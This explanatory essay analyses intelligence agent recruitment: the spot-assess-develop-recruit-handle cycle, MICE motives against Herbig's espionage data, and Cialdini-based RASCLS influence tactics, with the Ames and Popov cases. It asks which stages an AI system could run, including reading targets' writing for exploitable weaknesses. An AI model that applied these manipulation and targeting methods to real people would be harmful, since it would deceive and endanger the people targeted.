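# How intelligence services recruit agents, and which stages an AI system could run

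## The stages of agent recruitment and what each must achieve

In agent recruitment, an intelligence service persuades an outsider to work for it in secret. The outsider is usually a foreigner whose job gives them access, meaning they can see, take or do something the service wants. Recruitment is part of human intelligence, the gathering of information from people rather than from intercepted messages or satellite photographs.

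A case officer is an employee of an intelligence service who finds and runs its secret sources. An agent is a person the officer recruits to pass on secrets or carry out covert tasks. The CIA's *Spy Speak Glossary* uses "officer" for the CIA's own employees and "agent" for someone, typically a foreign citizen, who spies on their own country. Once the agent starts work, the case officer is also the agent's handler.

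Case officers spend much of their working lives talking to people. An AI system, meaning software built on a language model that can converse and act, can now talk for hours by text or voice. Whether it could do the officer's job is less clear, because conversation serves different purposes at different stages of a recruitment, and some of them may require a human to be there in person.

### The recruitment cycle

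Randy Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, lists six stages in the agent recruitment cycle: spotting, assessing, developing, recruiting, handling, and then either turnover to another officer or termination. The CIA's job notice for case officers lists the first five ("spot, assess, develop, recruit, and handle") but not turnover or termination.

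In an invented case, a foreign service wants to know how far a trade ministry will give way in a coming negotiation, and a case officer at the embassy hears that one of its officials drafts the ministry's position papers. Over the next weeks the officer learns that she sees the final versions, feels passed over for promotion, and is discreet. They begin to meet for lunch. After half a year she hands over an internal memo of no great importance. A month later the officer asks her to work for the service, and she agrees. For three years she delivers drafts for money. Then the officer's posting ends and a colleague takes over. Two years after that, the official moves to the pensions department, where she sees nothing the service wants, and the service ends the arrangement.

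Spotting starts when analysts or policymakers say what information they lack, and the officer looks for people in a position to supply it. *Cyber-enabled tradecraft and contemporary espionage* (Cunliffe, 2023) describes how contacts and existing agents helped during the Cold War by supplying classified telephone books of government employees. Much of this work is now done remotely. The Chinese hackers who broke into the US Office of Personnel Management in 2014 stole personal records on American officials and contractors, which could be used both to spot candidates and to begin assessing them. Spotting ends when the officer has a name and some reason to believe the person has access. A wrong name mostly wastes time, but a planted one can do far more harm, since a service that notices hackers in its files may leave false material there to lead them to a person it has chosen.

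Assessing means finding out whether the person's access is real, what might motivate them to spy, and whether they could cope with life as an agent. It ends with a decision to approach the person or drop them, but officers keep assessing those they recruit. L. K. Bekrenev's *Operational Contacts*, a paper on Soviet doctrine that the CIA later released, told officers to study the agent at every meeting and revise their view of the agent's sincerity. Information gathered from a distance is of limited help. Cunliffe cites Henry Crumpton, a former CIA officer who ran a risky six-month bugging operation that produced nothing, and who concluded that it was foolish to take such risks without first understanding the target better.

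A serious failure of assessment occurred at Khost, Afghanistan, in December 2009. Jordanian intelligence had recruited Humam al-Balawi and offered him to the CIA as a possible source inside al-Qaeda. He supplied information on al-Qaeda for months to prove his connections before his first meeting with CIA officers, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *CIA ignored Jordanian intelligence before suicide bombing in Khost, Afghanistan*. At that meeting he blew himself up, killing seven CIA employees. The agency's review found mistakes in the checks on his background and loyalties, according to RFE/RL's *CIA Says Bomber Not Fully Vetted*. His months of reporting from a distance were evidence of his access to al-Qaeda but poor evidence of his loyalty.

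Development is the slow stage. The officer builds a relationship, keeps assessing the person, and tests whether they will respond to a first small request for information. A favour, such as help with a visa, typically comes first. Some of this can happen online. Cunliffe describes a leaked British document in which staff of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, befriended targets under invented identities, sometimes in order to pass them on to SIS, the foreign intelligence service, for contact. Development succeeds when the officer has good grounds to expect the target to agree. It fails when the target loses interest or reports the contact. In one case, a Russian operative put pressure on an American diplomat by email, and the diplomat told security officials, who answered in the diplomat's name and arranged their own meeting with the Russian.

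An officer can also skip development and make what the trade calls a five-minute pitch to someone they have not cultivated. Victor Cherkashin, a former KGB officer, thought such approaches put great psychological pressure on the target and often failed.

In the pitch, the case officer asks the person to work for the service, and the answer decides whether the recruiting stage succeeds. Burkett writes that an exposed spy risks prison or death and almost certainly loses job and reputation, while nobody can enjoy the rewards openly. To agree, the person has to conclude that the benefits outweigh all this. Two proposed explanations of why some people do are MICE, a list of four motives, and RASCLS, a list of six principles of influence. Richard Holm, another former CIA officer, described making first contact by telephone, which kept the officer at a safe distance, and saving the pitch for a meeting,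 where the officer could judge the person's reaction and soften it.

A target who refuses now knows that the officer works for an intelligence service. Recruitment can also fail after the target agrees. Burkett reports that CIA training discourages coercion, because people forced into spying tend to be resentful, do only enough to avoid punishment, and have chances to double-cross the officer or turn violent. Recruiting too quickly is also dangerous. Bekrenev describes a Soviet officer who, in 1959, planned to meet a hastily recruited and barely assessed agent in a third country. The agent brought counterintelligence officers along, and only the precautions that headquarters had insisted on averted a disaster.

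Handling covers everything after the agent agrees to spy, including training, tasks, debriefing, payment, security and morale. It can last for decades. The agent must do their ordinary job well enough to keep their access while secretly doing a second one, and Burkett notes that many burn out, or start making so many mistakes that the officer has to suspend contact. The officer therefore has to keep renewing the agent's agreement. Joseph Wippl, reviewing a book by the former CIA officer Douglas London, highlights London's remark that a good case officer "re-recruits the agent every meeting" and notices changes in behaviour that might point to trouble. Burkett would judge how well a case is going by signs such as whether the agent discloses their own sub-sources, admits ignorance, and follows security instructions.

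Services can lose good agents through poor handling. Bekrenev complains that some agents refused to keep meeting officers who seemed timid, stiff or uninterested in their problems. One officer was ordered to tell an agent in danger to leave the country at once. Instead, he spent the meeting on other business, forbade the agent to travel without his approval, and scheduled their next meeting for six days later.

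Handling ends when the officer moves on, the agent loses access, or the risk grows too great. If the agent is still useful, the old officer must pass authority and trust to a new one, which is difficult because the recruitment worked through the agent's personal bond with the old officer. Marc Polymeropoulos, who spent 26 years at the CIA, recalls in Engelsberg Ideas' *The art of agent-running* an agent who told him, "really I am spying for you, not the US government." Bekrenev advised against changing officers frequently. Termination is also risky because the former agent still knows who the officers were and how they worked.

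### What the wartime service taught

Intelligence services were recruiting agents before much of this system existed. The Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the CIA's American forerunner in the Second World War, taught its officers very little about recruiting. Burkett reviewed the syllabuses and found that the preliminary school did not cover the subject, while the advanced school gave two of its 50 blocks of instruction to recruiting and handling agents. Officers of the Secret Intelligence branch, whose work depended on agents, got one more block, on rating sources.

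They also got a list of fourteen short pieces of advice. The officer was to survey the locality and the pool of possible agents, put quality before numbers because one bad agent can endanger an organisation, and learn a person's character, politics and religion before any approach. At first, concrete suggestions should come from the other side. The officer should keep a way out in case of refusal and give the impression from the start of belonging to a powerful organisation. The last item, in capitals, was "DO NOT TRY TO BUY PEOPLE."

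That made sense for officers looking for patriots in occupied countries, but much less sense in the Cold War, when, as Burkett says, money became the motive officers thought of first. Even during the war, the rule was less strict in practice than the capitals suggest. The OSS's *Secret Intelligence Field Manual* (1944) asked officers to prefer patriots and to treat pay as a reward, not an inducement, but it also advised them to agree a definite rate with agents who worked for money, and to watch for faked reports if pay depended on results.

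The list ends at the approach and doesn't cover running an agent or parting from one. The manual goes further. It covers giving a new agent simple tasks before harder ones, and helping agents in trouble and their families. Under its guidance on severing connections, the organisation's welfare comes before that of any individual, and the officer must be ruthless if necessary. Still, OSS officers largely improvised the stages that Burkett's contemporaries learn as a system.

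### Volunteers and dangles

Some agents enter the recruitment cycle partway through. A volunteer, or walk-in, offers to spy without any approach from the service, so the officer doesn't have to spot or pitch them. Many of the CIA's best agents have been volunteers, according to a case history on its website.

The same history explains why CIA officers in Moscow hesitated to answer volunteers. The KGB regularly sent out dangles, false volunteers under its control, to identify CIA officers for expulsion and learn how they worked. A service that answers every offer will eventually answer a dangle, but refusing all offers would mean losing the real volunteers too. Soviet military intelligence turned down most offers until its chief, Ivan Serov, made its officers listen to them. According to his *Work With Walk-ins* (1962), the officers had assumed that every offer was a provocation, and they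 told headquarters only when it was too late to correct a mistake.

They then had to assess the visitors. Serov wrote that most brought worthless "inventions" or documents, and that some proved under questioning to know little about what they were selling. Others were desperate for work, or were swindlers. Even good documents did not prove that a visitor was genuine, because the opposing service might sacrifice several important papers to make a dangle convincing. Serov thought it very difficult to assess motive quickly, and quoted a proverb about measuring seven times before cutting once.

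A volunteer still needs assessing, and often developing. Serov describes a man who brought a genuine NATO document to a Soviet embassy and wanted only to sell material item by item. He became a full agent only over a series of meetings, as the case officer took an interest in his family and won his confidence.

The internet has made it easier to volunteer as an agent, but no easier for a service to judge volunteers. Both the CIA and SIS accept offers through their websites. Russian media claimed in 2016 that two fraudsters had used the CIA's site to offer fake military secrets and had kept its officers interested for a while. Cunliffe sees a paradox in heavily surveilled countries such as Russia and China: the more dangerous making contact is, the more an officer needs to trust the person beforehand, and the fewer safe ways there are to build that trust. The argument is about senior officials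 living in Moscow or Beijing, and Cunliffe accepts that online methods work better where the target is easier to reach.

### What a meeting can do

Services have long used impersonal communication, which is contact without a meeting. It can be by letter, radio, telephone or internet, or by dead drop, a hiding place where one side leaves items for the other to collect. Avoiding meetings is safer because counterintelligence can catch both the officer and the agent if it is watching when they meet. Bekrenev wanted meetings with valuable, tested agents cut to one or two a year, or fewer. But in *Meeting with Agents*, another Soviet paper, A. A. Konovalov and V. S. Sokolov thought it almost impossible to do without meetings altogether.

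Their reasons and those of the other practitioners amount to five things a meeting can do. For every case, the sections that follow cover whether each of the five was done in person, through another channel, or not at all.

1. The officer can observe the person. A Soviet manual of 1970, which The Interpreter summarised in *Notes on Communication with the Agents' Network* (2018), counts it as a disadvantage of the dead drop that the officer can no longer follow the agent's moods, or study and vet the agent properly. David Gioe, a former CIA officer whom Cunliffe cites, believes for this reason that meetings will almost always keep some role. Cunliffe himself raises the possibility that online methods could cut them to a single meeting per case.

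2. The officer can prove who stands behind the offer. Anyone can write a message in the name of a famous service. Burkett calls the presence of the case officer, with the organisation implicitly behind them, the strongest reassurance that an agent is doing the right thing. It is not conclusive proof, since officers also lie about whom they work for, but a stranger on a screen has less to show.

3. The two can talk outside recorded channels. A Russian law of 2016 made companies store the content of communications for six months and the data about them for three years. Chinese state media reported the case of a low-level agent, "Li", whose foreign recruiter ran him for several years over the messaging service QQ. When investigators finally closed in, the recruiter's old chat logs led them to around forty more suspected spies. Meetings leave less behind, though not always nothing: Bekrenev describes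 trials in the early 1950s at which it emerged that counterintelligence had known in one case even the colour of the wrapper on a package.

4. They can exchange money and equipment, along with documents. Here the dead drop is an old and workable substitute. Its weakness, according to the 1970 manual, is that the material leaves the officer's hands, so that the other side may find it, swap in false papers, or wait nearby for whoever comes to collect.

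5. The officer can steady a frightened agent. Konovalov and Sokolov held that new agents needed meetings to firm them up, and that some who spied out of conviction wanted them because they had no other chance to talk to Soviet people. Polymeropoulos compares the case officer to a priest who hears confession; one of his former colleagues prayed with an agent whose country did not allow religion. Another agent, about to go home on a dangerous assignment, told his case officer that the officer would probably think of him once or twice a month, when a meeting was due. He would be thinking of the officer every day.

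## MICE: four motives and the records of caught spies

MICE is the best-known list of reasons why people agree to spy: money, ideology, compromise or coercion, and ego or excitement. In *The Psychology of Espionage*, Charney and Irvin (2016) trace the list to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States, though they suspect the idea was already popular. The list came from the common sense of the trade rather than from research. Burkett thinks the average case officer, asked why people spy, would still name these four motives.

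### The four motives

An agent who spies for money may be greedy, or may need to pay for debts, school fees or a relative's medical treatment. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst who hoped to retire into a well-paid consulting job. Tai Shen Kuo, a businessman, promised him a part in a new defence firm in Taiwan, took him to Las Vegas and paid for his gambling. A hidden FBI camera later filmed Kuo putting folded banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket in return for a look at a classified report. Bergersen believed the information was going to Taiwan, but Kuo was passing it to China.

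Ideology covers any belief or loyalty that a person puts ahead of their own country. *Changes in Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2008) gives the example of Ana Montes, whom Cuban intelligence recruited in 1984 while she was a graduate student. At the Cubans' suggestion, she looked for a job with better access and became a Cuba specialist at the US Defense Intelligence Agency. She spied for at least 16 years without a salary from Cuba. Her colleagues noticed her scorn for American policy in Latin America, but security officials cleared her each time they looked into the concerns. At her sentencing she said, "I felt morally obligated to help the island defend itself." According to Burkett, believers like Montes are the only agents most CIA officers can truly respect, and the ones counterintelligence officers fear most.

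The C can stand for compromise or coercion. In compromise, a person has made a mistake and comes to think that only the foreign service can save them from punishment. In coercion, the service makes the threat itself, for instance after a "honey trap", in which someone working for it seduces the target. CIA training discourages coercion because it breeds resentment. Burkett notes that the FBI can offer a suspect a choice between jail and cooperation, whereas a case officer abroad may be breaking local law just by meeting the agent. Charney and Irvin add that a coerced agent may try to break away at the first chance.

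Levchenko used ego to mean a desire for challenge and adventure. Burkett extends it to wounded pride, such as that of a military officer whose superiors passed him over because he would not "play politics". The invented trade ministry official in the previous section, who took money but also felt passed over, would fit under ego as well as money.

*The Psychology of Espionage* (Wilder, 2017) describes the case of William Kampiles, who spied partly for excitement. Kampiles joined the CIA in 1977 hoping to be a case officer, but was given a desk job in the operations centre and resigned under pressure. In 1978 he sold the Soviets a spy satellite's manual for $3,000, with a vague idea that his contact with them would persuade the CIA to use him as a double agent. He told the FBI he did it for the money and for "the glamour and the excitement".

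Charney and Irvin point out that ego could account for most of the list, since people also use money and causes to feel better about themselves. If that is right, the four motives overlap too much to be separate explanations.

### What Herbig counted

Herbig's two studies draw on a database kept by a research centre that the US Defense Department founded after the FBI caught the Navy spy John Walker in 1985. The 2008 study covers 173 Americans, and the 2017 edition covers 209, with cases up to 2015. Both group people by the year they began spying or trying to spy. Coders used a detailed codebook and worked mainly from press reports, biographies and other published accounts. They gave each person one motive or several ranked by importance, and Herbig calls the ranking "necessarily a subjective judgment".

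The categories only partly match MICE. Money and coercion appear in both, and "divided loyalties" is close to ideology. MICE groups disgruntlement, thrills, and recognition together under E. Ingratiation, the wish to please another person, has no separate category in MICE. The table uses the 2017 edition and counts people by their only or most important motive.

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
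|---|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Divided loyalties | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Disgruntlement | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Ingratiation | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recognition or ego | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Had more than one motive | 24 | 40 | 45 |

Money was therefore the sole or main motive for 44 percent of the first group, 63 percent of the second and 37 percent of the third. It was at least part of the motive for 41 people (60 percent) in the first group, 58 (78 percent) in the second and 37 (55 percent) in the third. The study's summary lists money as a motive for 28 percent of the latest group, but that figure is a share of all the motives coded, not of the people.

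Just over half of the 209 had more than one motive, and Bergersen is typical. Herbig ranks money as his main motive, followed by his wish to please a generous friend and then the career boost he expected. Bergersen denied that he did it for money and blamed drink and gambling.

Classifying a spy by a single MICE letter can hide other motives. Recognition, for example, was the main motive for only one person in the latest group but was among the motives of 18. Coercion, which is prominent in spy films, was the main motive for five people, all of whom began spying before 1980.

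Burkett cites Herbig's 2008 study for the claim that 47 percent of the spies active in the early period, and 74 percent of those revealed in the 1980s, said they spied for money. Both percentages are in Herbig's table, but they cover only spies with a single motive (20 of 43 in the early group and 26 of 35 in the next). Of everyone in those groups, 30 and 37 percent spied only for money. Adding those for whom money came first among several motives raises the shares to 45 and 67 percent. The table also groups spies by when they began spying, not when they were revealed, and coders assigned the motives. Burkett gives a total of 104 Americans, while the table has 136. The broader point still holds, because money was the sole or main motive for 77 of those 136, and its share rose.

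The trend after 1990 is much less certain. In 2008, divided loyalties seemed to have overtaken money as a motive, with 17 of 37 people against 10. By the 2017 edition, 30 more cases had brought the group to 67 and put money ahead again, by 25 to 24. Some of the change also comes from what counts as espionage. The later edition includes more people who leaked to the press, broke export laws or acted as unregistered foreign agents, and Herbig gives this as one reason divided loyalties have grown since the Cold War.

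The share of volunteers may be the most important figure for understanding recruitment. Volunteers made up 51 percent of the first group, 64 percent of the second and 59 percent of the third. Friends or relatives brought in another 30 people. Foreign intelligence services recruited the remaining 57, little more than a quarter of the total. Because these figures mostly describe people no case officer had picked out, they are weak evidence about which motives a case officer can use.

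They also cover only Americans who came to official notice, and a service's most successful agents may never be noticed. Nineteen of the latest group passed nothing before the authorities stopped them. Investigators look for unexplained wealth, so spies who take money may be easier to catch, which would inflate money's share of the recorded motives. People also describe their motives favorably after an arrest. Herbig prefers evidence from the time of the crime, but for some of the 209 the only evidence of motive is what they said later.

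### Personality and crisis

Many people need money or resent their employer, but very few of them spy. Wilder, writing in the CIA's journal, tries to explain why with three conditions: a troubled personality, an acute personal crisis, and an easy opportunity, meaning access to secrets and a buyer for them. The personalities Wilder describes are mainly psychopathic, narcissistic or immature. Much of the evidence comes from case studies and Project Slammer, a programme begun in 1983 in which US intelligence agencies interviewed more than 40 imprisoned spies. Wilder limits the account to people who spied out of self-interest, so it may not apply to someone like Montes.

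Jeffrey Carney's case shows how a crisis can help explain when someone acts on a motive. In 1983 Carney was a young US Air Force linguist in West Berlin. He had returned from a bitter visit home, was furious at losing his credentials as an instructor, and was coming to terms with being gay, which put his military career at risk. One night, after everyone he asked to go out with him said no, he drank alone and thought about suicide. Then he read about a Taiwanese pilot whom China had celebrated for defecting, and he took a taxi to Checkpoint Charlie and walked across. The East Germans persuaded him to go back to his base as a spy. Carney fits the ego category of MICE, but he had been resentful for some time, and that resentment does not explain why he crossed that night.

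Herbig's data give this idea only limited support. In the 2008 study, 57 of the 173 people had gone through a divorce, bereavement, new relationship, move or similar upheaval in the six to eight months before they began spying. The true number is probably higher, since press reports on minor cases rarely mention such events. But the study has no comparison group, and many people who never spy would also report a move or a new relationship in any given eight months.

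David Charney, the psychiatrist who wrote with Irvin, looks for a cause that underlies all the motives. He worked for the defence of three men caught spying on the United States: the FBI agents Earl Pitts and Robert Hanssen, and Brian Regan, an Air Force intelligence analyst. In *True Psychology of the Insider Spy*, Charney (2010) says he could see each of them for up to two hours a week over a year, and that he studied most of the other American cases in open sources. He concluded that the root of insider spying is "an intolerable sense of personal failure, as privately defined by that person".

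Pitts's motive can be read in several ways. He was a junior FBI agent in New York with a two-hour commute each way, credit card debts and loans from his parents, and he took more than $200,000 from the Soviets, which suggests he spied for money. Herbig uses him to illustrate disgruntlement, because what stood out to Pitts afterwards was his anger at the FBI: "I wanted to hurt them." Charney would see both the anger and the money as ways of dealing with a sense of failure.

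That may well be true of Pitts. As a general theory, it rests heavily on what three imprisoned men, looking back on ruined lives, told a member of their own defence team. It is also very hard to disprove. Irvin (2016), in *NOIR*, notes that the failure may be invisible to everyone else, and that a setback colleagues see as minor may feel devastating to the person concerned. An interviewer who looks for such a failure after the arrest will find one in almost anyone's life.

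Irvin's account of Charney's theory is more useful on what happens later. It sets out ten stages, from early experiences to brooding in prison. In the middle stages, the first excitement wears off, and the original problem may go away as debts are paid or a hated boss leaves. The spy carries on because confessing means prison and the handler will not let them quit. MICE describes why someone started spying, which after a few years may no longer be why they continue. Burkett also gives this as a reason to replace MICE.

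### Sorting and predicting

MICE sorts known cases reasonably well. Most of the 209 fit under at least one of its letters if E is defined very broadly, though half of them fit under two or more. MICE can also remind a case officer to ask about beliefs and grievances as well as debts.

The four motives can't reliably predict who will become a spy. Wilder reports that about 1.22 million people held active US top secret clearances in 2015, and that the FBI's busiest two years for espionage arrests, 1984 and 1985, produced 20 between them. Suppose that 20 of the 1.22 million were future spies, and that a test could identify all of them while wrongly flagging only 1 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 12,200 innocent people, or roughly 600 for each real spy. No actual test is close to that accurate, and checking for four very common motives would be much less so.

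Researchers who have tried to predict espionage say much the same. Charney calls the efforts "mostly blind alleys". Carson Eoyang, whose work Charney and Irvin summarise, argued that any screening by personality will reject people who would have stayed loyal and pass some who will not, because spies and "heroic patriots may share similar personal characteristics". Project Slammer found that spies usually had not considered espionage until they were already in a position of trust, so there may have been nothing to find when they applied. In CBS News' *Insider threat expert David Charney on why people spy*, Charney says that some people with a sense of failure drink, have affairs or quit their jobs instead of spying.

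A case officer faces an easier version of this problem than a security department does, because the officer only has to find someone who would agree to spy if asked. There may be many more of these people than those who would spy unprompted. Herbig's data can't show how many, because it covers only offenders and leaves out people who were short of money or angry at work but refused a recruiter's pitch.

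### What a person's writing gives away

Case officers have traditionally learned about people's motives by spending time with them. An AI system would often have only a person's messages, posts or letters, but these can still reveal a good deal, because people write about their debts, their politics and their bosses. Regan's letters offering American secrets to Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi asked for $13 million and complained about the paltry pension he would get after 20 years in the Air Force. Herbig classes his motive as money mixed with disgruntlement, and a reader of those letters could have reached the same view without meeting him.

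But Regan had already decided to spy when he wrote them, and he was addressing a buyer. Evidence from before the decision is harder to interpret. In 1985 the CIA officer Jim Nicholson wrote in his private journal that he was tired of American society, including its consumerism and hypocrisy. He turned to espionage only after the 1994 arrest of Aldrich Ames, another CIA officer, and Wilder attributes his decision to shame at having no savings and frustration that he could not give his children a wealthier life. The journal was as candid a source as an outsider could hope for, but it was written about nine years too early and, read on its own, suggests ideology rather than money as the motive.

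At least one service used people's private words in this way. After Carney deserted to East Berlin in 1985, East German intelligence had him transcribe intercepted conversations of American military and embassy staff. He worked out their responsibilities, attitudes and relationships, and when someone seemed vulnerable, he wrote an assessment and suggested how to approach them. Carney says his employers prized the work, but that doesn't show it led to any recruitments. His service in the American military also gave him an advantage over most outsiders.

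Wilder argues in *The Psychology of Espionage and Leaking in the Digital Age* (2017) that online tools now help intelligence services find and develop candidates as effectively as they help retailers find customers. The comparison is plausible for spotting but less convincing for judging motive, because a case officer who misjudges one target may be reported to counterintelligence, whereas a retailer loses almost nothing when an advertisement reaches the wrong person.

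Written traces can show that someone is in debt, angry or devoted to a cause. They are much less reliable evidence of which of these matters most to the person, especially when the person may not know. They will not include a humiliation that the person has never mentioned. They also cannot show whether someone who complains about an employer would betray it. Montes's colleagues heard her opinions at work for years, and the security officials who looked into those opinions still concluded that she could be trusted.

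## RASCLS: six principles of influence and the case of Aldrich Ames

In April 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer in the middle of a divorce, decided to make a single sale of information to the KGB. He headed the counterintelligence branch for Soviet operations, which gave him access to almost any CIA case involving Soviet intelligence officers. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), the CIA had also trained him to recruit and run agents. His separation agreement had left him with about $46,000 in debts and payments to his wife, and he asked the KGB for $50,000.

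On 16 April Ames walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and left an envelope for the senior KGB officer there. The letter described two or three Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA. The CIA believed they were dangles, so he thought he was selling the KGB what it already knew. To show he was genuine, he enclosed a page from an internal CIA directory with his own name highlighted. A month later the KGB paid him in cash. After his arrest he told the committee's chairman, "I figured I was finished."

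Less than four weeks after the payment, Ames gave the KGB documents identifying more than ten people who were secretly working for the CIA and FBI. An official review published by the National Security Archive concluded that his information led to the execution of at least ten of these sources. He spied for nine years.

Burkett uses the case to argue that MICE can't explain enough, relying on a memoir by Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's chief of counterintelligence at the embassy. By Cherkashin's account, he neither threatened Ames nor haggled with him. He said that the KGB's only concern was Ames's safety and that it would follow any rules Ames set. But any CIA agent inside the KGB might hear about Ames and report him, and the KGB could not guard against agents it didn't know about. Ames took out a notepad, listed almost every agent the CIA had in the Soviet Union, and told Cherkashin to make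 sure they didn't learn anything about him.

Debt explains why Ames went to the embassy, but in Burkett's view it does not explain why he gave away so much more just after being rescued from his debts. Adding a second MICE motive, the fear of exposure, still leaves out how Cherkashin turned that fear into a problem the two men would solve together.

Ames gave investigators a different account. He said he had handed over the documents on 13 June, in plastic bags weighing five to seven pounds, to Sergey Chuvakhin, a Soviet diplomat who acted as go-between. He said nobody at the KGB had prompted him or promised him more money. "I'm still puzzled as to what took me to the next steps," he told the chairman of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. He said he had realised that he had crossed a line and could never step back, and had believed that he could have as much money as he would ever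 use.

Neither Cherkashin nor Ames is an ideal witness. The subtitle of Cherkashin's memoir calls him the man who recruited Ames, so he had a reputation to protect. Ames told the chairman that he had planned a "one time deal", but told the FBI that he had left his first letter open-ended so that the Soviets would expect more. The KGB's reply proposed to keep using Chuvakhin as an intermediary, which suggests that it hoped for more than one sale.

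The two accounts agree that Ames acted partly out of fear. He admitted that he named the agents partly because they were best placed to expose him. The accounts disagree about whether a KGB officer suggested this to him, and Burkett's use of the case depends on the answer. If Ames is right, nobody persuaded him to take the most damaging step of his career as a spy.

### Cialdini's six principles

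Burkett's alternative to MICE comes from Robert Cialdini, an American psychologist who studied why people say yes to requests. He argued that people can't weigh up every request, so they rely on shortcuts that usually serve them well. Salespeople, fundraisers and confidence tricksters learn to trigger these shortcuts. Cialdini described six of them in a 1984 book, and Steve Kleinman, a colleague of Burkett's, arranged their initials into RASCLS: reciprocation, authority, scarcity, commitment and consistency, liking, and social proof. Burkett thinks the CIA's "natural recruiters" already use them without knowing the psychology behind their success, so the agency treats their skill as a gift and misses chances to teach it.

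Reciprocation is the obligation people feel to return a favour. Officers use it mainly at the start of the recruitment cycle, when they help with some small need the target has mentioned. The favour creates a sense of debt and gives the two a reason to meet again. The same principle underlies one of the first rules CIA trainees learn, to bring food and drink to every meeting, even a short one in a moving car. An instructor asked about the rule would probably say that it builds rapport, or that they had learned it that way. *Hotels re-explored*, a study of appeals to hotel guests, cites evidence that people return favours even when the giver will never find out.

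A concession can also count as a favour. Cialdini describes a Boy Scout who offered him a five-dollar circus ticket and, when he hesitated, chocolate bars at a dollar each. Cialdini bought two, though he says he doesn't like chocolate. Psychologists call this the door-in-the-face technique. A person who has turned down a large request becomes more likely to accept a smaller one. Burkett suggests that the technique can make an agent's first tasks feel less demanding.

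Authority works because people learn from childhood that obeying it brings rewards and resisting it brings punishment. Burkett says officers can use it at nearly every stage after assessment. During development, they hint at powers beyond their supposed job, such as hiring well-paid consultants. At the pitch, they can suggest that the US government backs the offer. During handling, their authority comes more from competence, because the agent sees only part of the operation and has to trust the officer's training and security advice.

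People also want things more when they are scarce, and more still when someone offers them something and then withdraws it. Officers use this principle in the pitch, when a target who has talked for months about wanting change learns that the chance to act won't last. Burkett sees urgency as an answer to the free-rider problem, in which people who would welcome a result prefer to let others take the risks. A deadline discourages waiting, but it also leaves the officer less time to assess the target, a drawback Burkett does not discuss. Bekrenev's officer recruited an agent hastily and narrowly escaped harm when the agent brought counterintelligence officers to their meeting.

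The fourth principle, commitment and consistency, bears most directly on how an acquaintance becomes a spy. People like to see themselves as consistent, so a small step makes a larger one easier to justify, especially if they took the first step in public or in writing. Burkett places this principle between the development and recruiting stages. The classic first step is handing over an internal telephone directory. Someone who has done so, and sees this as helping two countries understand each other, can regard sharing more sensitive material as further cooperation.

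Burkett says this need not involve blackmail. The officer may not intend any, but the person who handed over the directory has probably broken a rule and may feel trapped even if nobody mentions it. Ames's description of a line he could never step back over sounds like that feeling. It fits compromise, the C in MICE, at least as well as it fits a wish to be consistent.

The supporting example comes from the Korean War, when Chinese and North Korean captors persuaded some US Air Force officers to say on film that they had dropped "germ bombs". The captors began by asking prisoners to admit that life in America was not perfect, then had them write the admission down, expand on it and defend it. Burkett says they did this without threats or torture, and that it worked only on some prisoners. But the captors still decided when the men ate and whether they went home, so the episode is a poor guide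 to how someone free to end the conversation and leave would act.

Liking matters throughout the cycle. CIA trainees learn that people like those who resemble them, and Burkett recommends looking for common ground in family, hobbies or outlook and giving plenty of praise. The officer begins as an associate, becomes a friend and then a confidant, until the agent believes that the officer may be the only person who truly understands them. A close relationship also helps the officer assess the agent, because people tell their friends where they feel undervalued.

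Social proof, the principle that people in unfamiliar situations look at what others are doing, is harder to apply to espionage because agents never see other agents at work. During handling, the officer can describe what earlier agents did successfully, or remind a nervous agent of people who made the same choice, such as Ryszard Kuklinski, a Polish colonel who spied for the CIA. Burkett also uses social proof, together with commitment, to explain why Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for the CIA and SIS from 1961 to 1963, kept going after it was clear that the Soviet authorities were closing in. But his explanation, that people who have sacrificed a great deal cling to the beliefs they sacrificed it for, involves only commitment, since Penkovsky had nobody to imitate.

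### Popov and Kisevalter

Pyotr Popov was a lieutenant colonel in Soviet military intelligence who began selling secrets to the Americans in Vienna in 1953. Money is unlikely to have been his only motive. The usual explanation is that he had both a wife and a mistress to support, but he probably received only a few thousand dollars in five years of spying, before the Soviets caught and executed him.

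Burkett gives much of the credit to Popov's case officer, George Kisevalter. Kisevalter strongly reminded Popov of an older brother who had opposed the Soviet regime, so Popov liked him and accepted his authority. Besides paying Popov, Kisevalter helped him look like a competent intelligence officer to his Soviet superiors, a favour that called for something in return. He also encouraged Popov's feeling that the Soviet state had betrayed the peasants and that only the United States was strong enough to help them free themselves. Burkett counts this encouragement as an example of commitment and consistency.

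This is a better account of Popov than "money", but mostly because it contains more facts about him. His anger on behalf of the peasants is an ideological motive, and anyone using MICE who knew about it would have recorded ideology as well as money. Calling it commitment and consistency is a stretch, because Burkett doesn't mention any earlier promise or small act that Popov was trying to live up to. The resemblance to his brother was luck, and it doesn't fit MICE because it concerns the relationship between the two men rather than a motive Popov had before they met.

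The labels also fit Ames poorly. Burkett says Cherkashin flattered him, which would be liking, but the conversation the article quotes contains reassurance and no obvious flattery. Burkett puts the partnership's steady pay under commitment and consistency, though it could simply count as money. By May 1989 the KGB had paid Ames more than $1.8 million and set aside another $900,000 for him. Ames went to the embassy for money, and with sums like that on offer, he could easily have kept spying for the same reason.

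### Influence and control

Burkett thinks the choice of list matters partly because it affects how officers treat their agents. An officer who thinks in terms of MICE looks for weaknesses to exploit, and may come to see agents as flawed people who need to be punished or coerced into line. Officers then argue about how much "control" they have over a source, and tie that control to something they can measure, usually pay.

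Christopher Felix, a post-war American operations officer whom Burkett quotes, often saw colleagues discipline agents by cutting off their money. If it worked, he wrote, it reduced the agent to "a mere pensioner". The agent's information often became unreliable, and in a political operation the effect could be fatal. Cutting off money is especially damaging when the officer has misread the agent's motive, because a committed agent starts to feel like hired help.

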